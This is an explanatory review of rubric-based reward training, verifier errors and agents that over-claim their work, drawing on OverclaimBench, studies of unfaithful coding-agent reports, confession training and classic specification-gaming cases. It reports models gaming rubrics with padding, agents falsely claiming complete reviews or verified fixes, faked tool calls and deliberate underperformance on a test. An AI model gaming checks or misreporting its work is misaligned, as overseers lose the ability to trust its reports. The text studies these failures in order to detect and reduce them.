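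By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel found that most of what the model newly got credit for was not in its answers. The share of new credit that was unearned rose in the same way in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy did not help. This share also rises when genuine improvement slows. Judging by the HealthBench scores, unearned credit probably increased and genuine improvement probably slowed. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and slipped back to 0.28 by step 450. With the strong one, it reached 0.32 and stayed there.

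The remaining 15–21% under the strong verifier is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a score on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier scored 80, and the weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been correct.

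GPT-5.4 then explained each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and the researchers sorted them into three types. The examples in this table apply those types to the incident report.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | gives the times of failure and recovery | the time of failure alone |
| something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | recommends an alert and explains why the team needs it | the recommendation alone |
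| the match is too loose | 29.4% | states that the log shows no cause | a paragraph about possible causes |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common error, at 32.9%, was marking a two-part criterion as met when only one part was. The verifier's instructions already required every part to be met, so a firmer instruction may not help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones is a more promising fix.

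A developer who can't use the panel needs another way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose putting the rubric into the trained model's prompt, collecting its answers, and measuring how much less probability the model assigns to those answers when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. The gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

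In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when the rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it was not. Hundreds of steps of training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were, and training taught it to do only a small part of that without being told.

### When the rubric has gaps

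A perfect verifier would still reward the wrong answers if the rubric left out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

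| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. Overall quality fell less with a stronger verifier. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 points in science.

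All these judges are models, and their instructions probably made the reversal larger. The prompt instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims, not their share, which works against longer answers. But a separate experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the direction of the result. Two other judges, who saw no rubric, compared a medical model trained on rubrics with the same model before that training. They preferred the earlier version in 66% and 94% of pairs.

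This also weakens the medical evidence for rubric rewards. Gunjal and colleagues measured their 31% gain on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also gained a lot on that benchmark, but its overall quality fell. The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench's own questions, where the panel's overall rating without a rubric still fell by 0.24 points.

### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward inclusion too heavily. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. A *presence criterion* requires the answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. An *absence criterion* requires it to avoid something, such as a false statement. Presence criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria had 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

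During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer. Specific factual statements, which require knowledge of the case, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

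It is easier to list the points an answer should include than the faults it should avoid, because a good answer has a limited number of important points. A rubric writer can read a reference answer and turn each point into a criterion. There is no similar limit on the ways an answer can go wrong. An incident report can name many different false causes, and it can also be bloated, overconfident or misleading without containing a false sentence. The criterion "contains no false statements" covers all the false causes and is easy to write, but it is harder to mark than "gives the time of failure" because the verifier has to check every claim in the report instead of finding one.

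The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and answers that met more presence criteria than others to the same prompt tended to be longer and contain more wrong claims. Absence criteria showed no link with length. The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to presence criteria, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra claims. Establishing the cause would require repeating the training with weight shifted from presence to absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. They also ran each configuration only once.

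*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults a rubric can have, including missing criteria, subjective language, redundancy and badly set weights. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five experts who voted on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the less essential criteria tended to have more weight. Because the voters were simulated, the human experts' weights may sometimes have been right.

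Aich and colleagues also calculate how much of its score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. Under the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that gets the dose wrong can still keep 81% of its score.

Faults like these are hard to spot by reading. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the damage. It was right 57% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier based on 17 measurements of each rubric named the damage correctly 75% of the time. However, the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, and a developer with a new rubric has no such original to compare it with.

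### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random subset of its criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns credit only on some steps.

In GRPO, an answer's *advantage* is how far its reward exceeds the average for its group. Suppose one answer gets an advantage of 0.8 from a single criterion, and another gets the same advantage from eight criteria that contribute 0.1 each. If the software drops half the criteria at random, both advantages average 0.4. But the first answer gets either 0.8 or nothing, while the second usually gets close to 0.4. This noise should make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang, Guo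 and colleagues call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the models' answers on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. These are the results for the largest model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
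|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across all model sizes, dropout raised the late score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have been far better than either, but finding the peak requires a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the verifier. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine made the late score slightly worse than dropping none.

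Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late scores further.

This remedy mainly addresses mistakes by the verifier. The stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the experiment couldn't detect damage that the rubrics don't cover. Dropping some of the presence criteria doesn't add a penalty for padding or false claims.

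### Making criteria stand or fall together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as they do for the wrong dose of bicarbonate. In another case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." A model trained with a weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

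The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Write *q*ᵢ = 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *W*ₖ for the total weight of group *k*. The reward is

*R* = Σ *W*ₖ · (product of *q*ᵢ over group *k*) / Σ *W*ₖ.

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had one group for the treatment (the full requirement, the dose, the reason for giving only part and the risk) and another for the working (the steps, the patient's values and the base deficit). The first group would weigh 3.6 and the second 1.7. The long answer with the wrong dose would drop from 0.81 to 0.32. The bare correct answer would drop from 0.19 to zero because it completes neither group.

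Each group also has a *failure clause*, which removes all credit for the group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The clause is in effect an absence criterion that extra material cannot outweigh.

The researchers measured *coverage*, the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

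| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, so adding up the individual scores was part of the problem. Most of the loss remained, which is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since a version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 for appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version, worked about as well as ProRubric and doesn't require grouping the criteria.

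Grouping may also make verification harder, because it produces the kind of compound criterion for which Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers most often gave mistaken credit. ProRubric's verifier gives one verdict for a whole group, so a weak verifier that accepts a response meeting only half of the group's criteria would award the full weight. The experiments don't measure how often this happened.

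A simpler method did better in medicine. Training the same model to imitate a collection of good answers, without any reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced a slightly higher HealthBench score than ProRubric. But this training did more harm outside medicine. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

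The effect of the weighted sum also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The researchers don't know why it rose there, but suggest that models may work added material into the piece instead of attaching it at the end.

The most widely useful part of the paper may be a test that anyone with a rubric and a verifier can run before training to see which changes to an answer raise the reward. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase.

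### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by trying to exploit them. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process can repeat for up to seven rounds.

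In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two answers a higher score. Their repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best existing method. Repairs based on actual bad answers worked better than repairs based only on a model's descriptions of possible defects, which reached 71.7%. The average number of criteria barely rose, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

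The repaired rubrics also worked well as rewards, giving the best result in 13 of 15 cases across three models and five measures of quality. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best existing method. Because this win rate is adjusted for length, longer answers are an unlikely explanation for the gain.

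Those benchmarks measure general quality, and the experiment didn't track whether the rubric score and true quality diverged during training. A model in training tries far more answers than the attacker did in seven rounds, so it may find weaknesses in the rubric that the attacker missed. The method also relies on models to confirm each defect, and a mistaken judge can add a bad criterion. A criterion that checks where Paris is catches one false statement about France, but an answer can contain many others.

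### Adding criteria against known tricks

Developers can also add a criterion against a trick after it appears. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier and proposed criteria that penalize this. The rule against off-topic material in the checklist experiments is a similar fix.

This takes little work when one criterion fits every prompt, but it only covers tricks that somebody has already noticed. Criteria for particular prompts are harder to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their medical rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest the model that wrote the pitfalls couldn't predict the trained model's mistakes.

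One of the most useful absence criteria for an incident report, and an easy one to predict, is that the report names no cause that the log doesn't support. The verifier can mark this reliably only if it has both the log and the report.

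## Reports that claim more work than was done

The last field on the incident form, "Fix verified", is about the writer's own work. A truthful "yes" requires somebody to reproduce the fault, apply the fix and check that the fault has gone, but the writer can enter "yes" without any of this being done. The same is true of "done" and "all files reviewed", even in a report with no form. These words are equally easy to write for any task, so a false claim saves more effort when the task is long or dull.

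The difference matters most when a model works as an *agent*, opening files, running commands and editing code, sometimes for hours, before reporting back. The person who set the task seldom follows each step, so the report may be all they read before accepting the work.

A false statement in such a report can be an ordinary error, a fabrication about the outside world, or an over-claim about the agent's own work.

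| Statement | What happened | Kind | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The disk filled up at 14:02." | the agent misread a time in the log | ordinary error | the log |
| "Customers were frustrated." | the agent had no messages from customers | fabrication | the lack of any source |
| "I checked all twelve log files." | the agent opened nine | over-claim about its own work | the record of its actions |

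Overclaiming is the easiest of these problems to prove, because software records every file an agent opens and every command it runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. Applying this definition doesn't require judging whether the agent meant to deceive or whether its work was good. An agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately, or succeed and still claim checks it never ran.

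### Files that nobody opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the tasks are feasible. The files for each one fit into every model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). The prompts include a request for the agent to report how it scoped its review, and they put no pressure on it to lie.

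Eight commercial models ran in their own companies' command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's report alongside the list of opened files and judged whether the report acknowledged the unopened files, didn't mention them or claimed a full review.

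Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the unopened files. These figures are for seven of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
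| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| all twelve | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Skipping files isn't wrong in itself. A good engineer might search for the relevant files and say that they skipped the rest. In a fifth of the incomplete reviews, the reviewer did say that it had skipped some files.

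The ranking of the models depends on whether failing to mention a gap in the review counts against them. Grok 4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but usually because it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it. A developer who penalized only false statements would prefer Grok's reports, although 76% of its reports on incomplete reviews gave the reader no warning, compared with 59% of Opus 5's.

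If a run opened every file, the measure did not count a claim to have read everything against it, even if the run had retrieved only some of the lines. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% retrieved fewer than half of the lines.

### Missed defects and delegated work

The researchers had planted defects in the files, of a kind that might decide whether a release goes ahead. In a second judgment, the same model recorded which of these defects each report identified.

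| Report | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| left out the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| claimed a full review it had not done | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim doesn't cause the miss, but it removes the reader's reason to look again. By these counts, 58% of all missed defects were in reports that concealed a gap.

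One way to reduce the number of unread files is to share the reading among several agents. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited *subagents*, helpers that do part of the main agent's job. Requiring subagents clearly increased the share of runs that covered every file, except with GPT-5.6 Terra. But in 50.3% of the reviews that were still incomplete, the report claimed the review was complete, and in 83% to 100%, depending on the model, it did not disclose the gap. The rate of misleading reports on incomplete reviews rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models.

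This doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest. Subagents probably finished the easier reviews, so the ones left incomplete may differ from those left incomplete without delegation. Delegation also makes it harder to trace a false claim to its source. If a subagent reports that it read a folder and the main agent repeats this, the evidence against the claim may be in the subagent's record rather than the main agent's. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

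The percentages should not be applied to agent work in general. The study used only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues gave them large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce over-claiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. The judge was a Claude model too, though judging was fairly easy because the model was given the list of opened files. The main result is unlikely to depend on these details, because every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete runs.

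### "Done" in real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' work reports from ordinary software projects, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. In a random sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those reports contained more than one such claim.

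To see what such claims look like, the team separately collected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent had sent its code to the wrong place |
| misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 open to-do items, when the folder held ten |
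| faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | an audio component blamed for silence, though no test had isolated it |
| misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the developer's request for review used a different copy of the project. Another agent used a stand-in for the real program to test whether a plug-in would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the developer that startup would not hang, but it hung at the next attempt. Both agents treated a passed check as proof of something it did not cover, so the check was a proxy, just as a filled field is.

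Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed, the type of error closest to those in OverclaimBench. That share is probably too low, because developers notice a program that still crashes much more readily than a file that was never read. The collection also covers only public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions.

False reports also take up time. After a challenge, the median case took three more messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and a tenth of cases took more than half an hour. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases and 18% in other sessions, although a program that doesn't work would annoy them even if the report were honest.

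### What system cards measure

AI companies now test for this behaviour and publish the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two such tests. In the first, a model does coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, and is scored on how often it makes misleading statements about what it has done, which tools it can use, what it has verified or what is still running. In the second, the model needs a search tool that is unavailable, and fails if its final message does not say so. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed the search test ten times as often.

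OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, while a monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI gives "overclaiming success" as an example of low severity. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but these figures also include other faults. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to. A false report that a service is "deployed and healthy" could easily meet that description, so the severity of an over-claim depends on what the reader does with it.

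The improvement may not have continued. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures as a comparison model, which Owen does not name.

Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering summary of one of those cards, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its OverclaimBench runs. The tests differ too much for either figure to refute the other, but a low rate on a company's own test doesn't guarantee accurate reports on a different kind of task.

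The effort of checking can't explain every skipped check, either. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the same card, describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

### Why an agent might claim too much

One explanation is that graders in training reward apparent success. Suppose an agent has finished only part of a task. The grader gives 1 to a report of complete success, *a* to a report that admits the gap, and 0 to a false claim that it catches, which it does with probability *q*. A false claim then earns 1 − *q* on average, so admitting the gap pays better only if

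*a* > 1 − *q*.

A grader that reads only the final report may catch few false claims of completed work. If a false claim scores 1 when missed and 0 when caught, its average score is 0.9 with a grader that catches one in ten, and 0.5 with one that catches half. Admitting that the work wasn't done has to score more than that average to be the better choice.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's own explanation that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to simulated tool results, which raised a judge's scores but not accuracy. They also cite a test in which the judge was harder to fool, and persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

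A second possibility is that the graders never rewarded a false claim, because none occurred in training. If the training tasks were all short enough to finish, every report of completion was true. A model that had learned to finish the work would then have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to end with a report of completion. The two models would behave differently only on a longer task after release. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

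The agent may also lose track of what it has done. After hundreds of tool calls, it might honestly mistake a file it saw in a listing for one it had read. This explanation doesn't fit the OverclaimBench results very well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, and it is hard to overlook that much unread material. More capable models in the same family were also no more honest about incomplete reviews, although they should be better at keeping track.

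To test the memory explanation further, software could give the agent a list of the files it has not opened just before it writes its report. If the false claims mostly stop, the agent had lost track of what it had opened, but if they continue, forgetting is at most part of the explanation. In the study of lists with a minimum length, one model padded the list even though its reasoning usually included the fact that the document had too few items.

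Distinguishing the other two explanations requires access to training records. If graders caused the problem, the records should contain false reports of completion that earned high rewards, and these should become more common as training continues. If the goal generalized wrongly, false reports should be almost absent from training and appear when tasks become longer. A developer could also train one copy of a model on short tasks alone and another on a mix of short and long tasks, using a grader that sees only the report. If the copy trained on the mix over-claimed more, that would suggest the grader was the cause. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and both may be true of the same model.

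### Rewarding admissions and checking logs

The inequality *a* > 1 − *q* suggests two remedies: pay more for an admission, or catch more false claims.

After o3, OpenAI trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and misled the reader in 93.6%. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without the training. One plausible reason for the poor result is that a broken tool gives the model an obstacle to report, while an agent that leaves a review unfinished just stops reading without meeting one.

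Rewarding admissions also has a limit. If an admission gets a reward of 0.9, finishing the job adds only 0.1, which may not be enough to train a model to do tedious work. Raising *q* doesn't have this drawback.

A short program can catch some false claims. For example, software that records which files an agent opens can write "31 of 40 files opened" into the report, so the agent doesn't have to fill in that field. A claim such as "fix verified" is harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether the test in the log is relevant to the fault. Yang and colleagues built a detector for such claims, FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra compares each claim with the agent's record, guided by the researchers' categories. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims,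 the figures were 60% and 79%. These results cover only claims that the researchers had identified and could settle, and the researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

A detector that works for reviewing reports may still fail as a training reward. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained against it could learn to evade it, and that penalizing only false claims encourages the model to leave things out. One agent in their study reported that it had updated seven places in a program when it had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also omit the six updates the agent did make. They propose giving a grader an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much, all on the same work. A good grader should give all three the same credit for the work but rank the accurate one highest as a report.

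The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, which leaves the main reward unchanged and adds a second one. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession* that lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. An admission in the confession never lowers the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and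 earn another for admitting it.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect models to confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader is the better option. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check one specific admission. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, the model earns more reward by confessing honestly than by lying.

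OpenAI tested this by using a deliberately weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as a letter that had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their length. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

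Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

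A confession is also a form, with fields for objectives, compliance and uncertainties. It is better designed than the incident form because every field has room for an honest answer and the model loses nothing by giving one. But a model can write "fully complied" as easily as "done". The easiest lie is a bare statement that nothing went wrong. A judge could pick apart an elaborate story, but checking the bare statement may be as hard as checking the original work. The word-count experiment is encouraging on this point, though a word count is much easier to check than a security audit.

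Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer the questions on the form honestly and leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In a newer training run, confessions generally became better at linking bad behaviour to a failed objective, but they got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those failures, which were borderline, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it wanted to avoid triggering a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

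OpenAI presents the confession method as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Most failures to confess came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions should therefore help most if agents still have the information that they skipped files, and least if they have lost track of what they opened. Comparing a confession after each OverclaimBench run with the list of opened files would test both the remedy and the memory explanation.

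## How this compares with specification gaming in reinforcement learning

Padded summaries and invented causes resemble a problem that developers of game-playing programs and simulated robots met years earlier. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies homework answers and gets a good mark without learning the material. Specification gaming is a broader term than reward hacking, which requires a reward used in training, because a specification can be any statement of what to do, including a form.

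If a model that fills in a form is gaming it in this sense, much of what researchers know about badly designed rewards should also apply to badly designed forms. If the model is doing something else, a better form may not fix the problem.

### The boat and the brick

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent to raise this score, assuming that a high score would mean good racing (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than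 human players.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that helps an agent learn a distant goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are *potential-based*. To build a reward of that kind, a designer gives each state *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered so far, and rewards a move from *s* to *s*′ with

Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

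leaving aside any discount for later rewards. A boat that circles back to where it started then earns nothing for the lap, because the gains and losses cancel. Points for targets that reappear don't cancel, so every lap pays again. A reward for length has the same fault, since a story can repeat its epilogue and collect each time.

In the other classic case, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack.

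In one version, the program calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. That face is on top when the brick is upside down, so the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up.

Popov and colleagues found two more faults while designing the reward. One version produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm did not stack the brick because it would have lost the lifting reward before the stacking reward began. The arms they eventually trained stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, so the famous flip was a mistake made while developing a system that worked.

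Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. The resulting specification is a short rubric, and it leaves a loophole if the designer forgets a line.

### The same parts in a written text

The table compares these two cases with three kinds of written text. The writer of the padded summary had to reach 280 characters with too few facts.

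| Case | Target | Proxy | Optimiser | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat race | finish quickly | points for targets | reinforcement learning | the game's score |
| brick stacking | one brick on the other | height of a point on the brick | reinforcement learning | reward during each trial |
| padded summary | a full account of the failure | number of characters | none during writing | none, unless software sends back short texts |
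| required root cause | the real cause | a permitted entry | none during writing | none, unless software sends back rejected forms |
| model trained on a rubric | a good answer | weighted share of criteria met | reinforcement learning | the verifier's marks |

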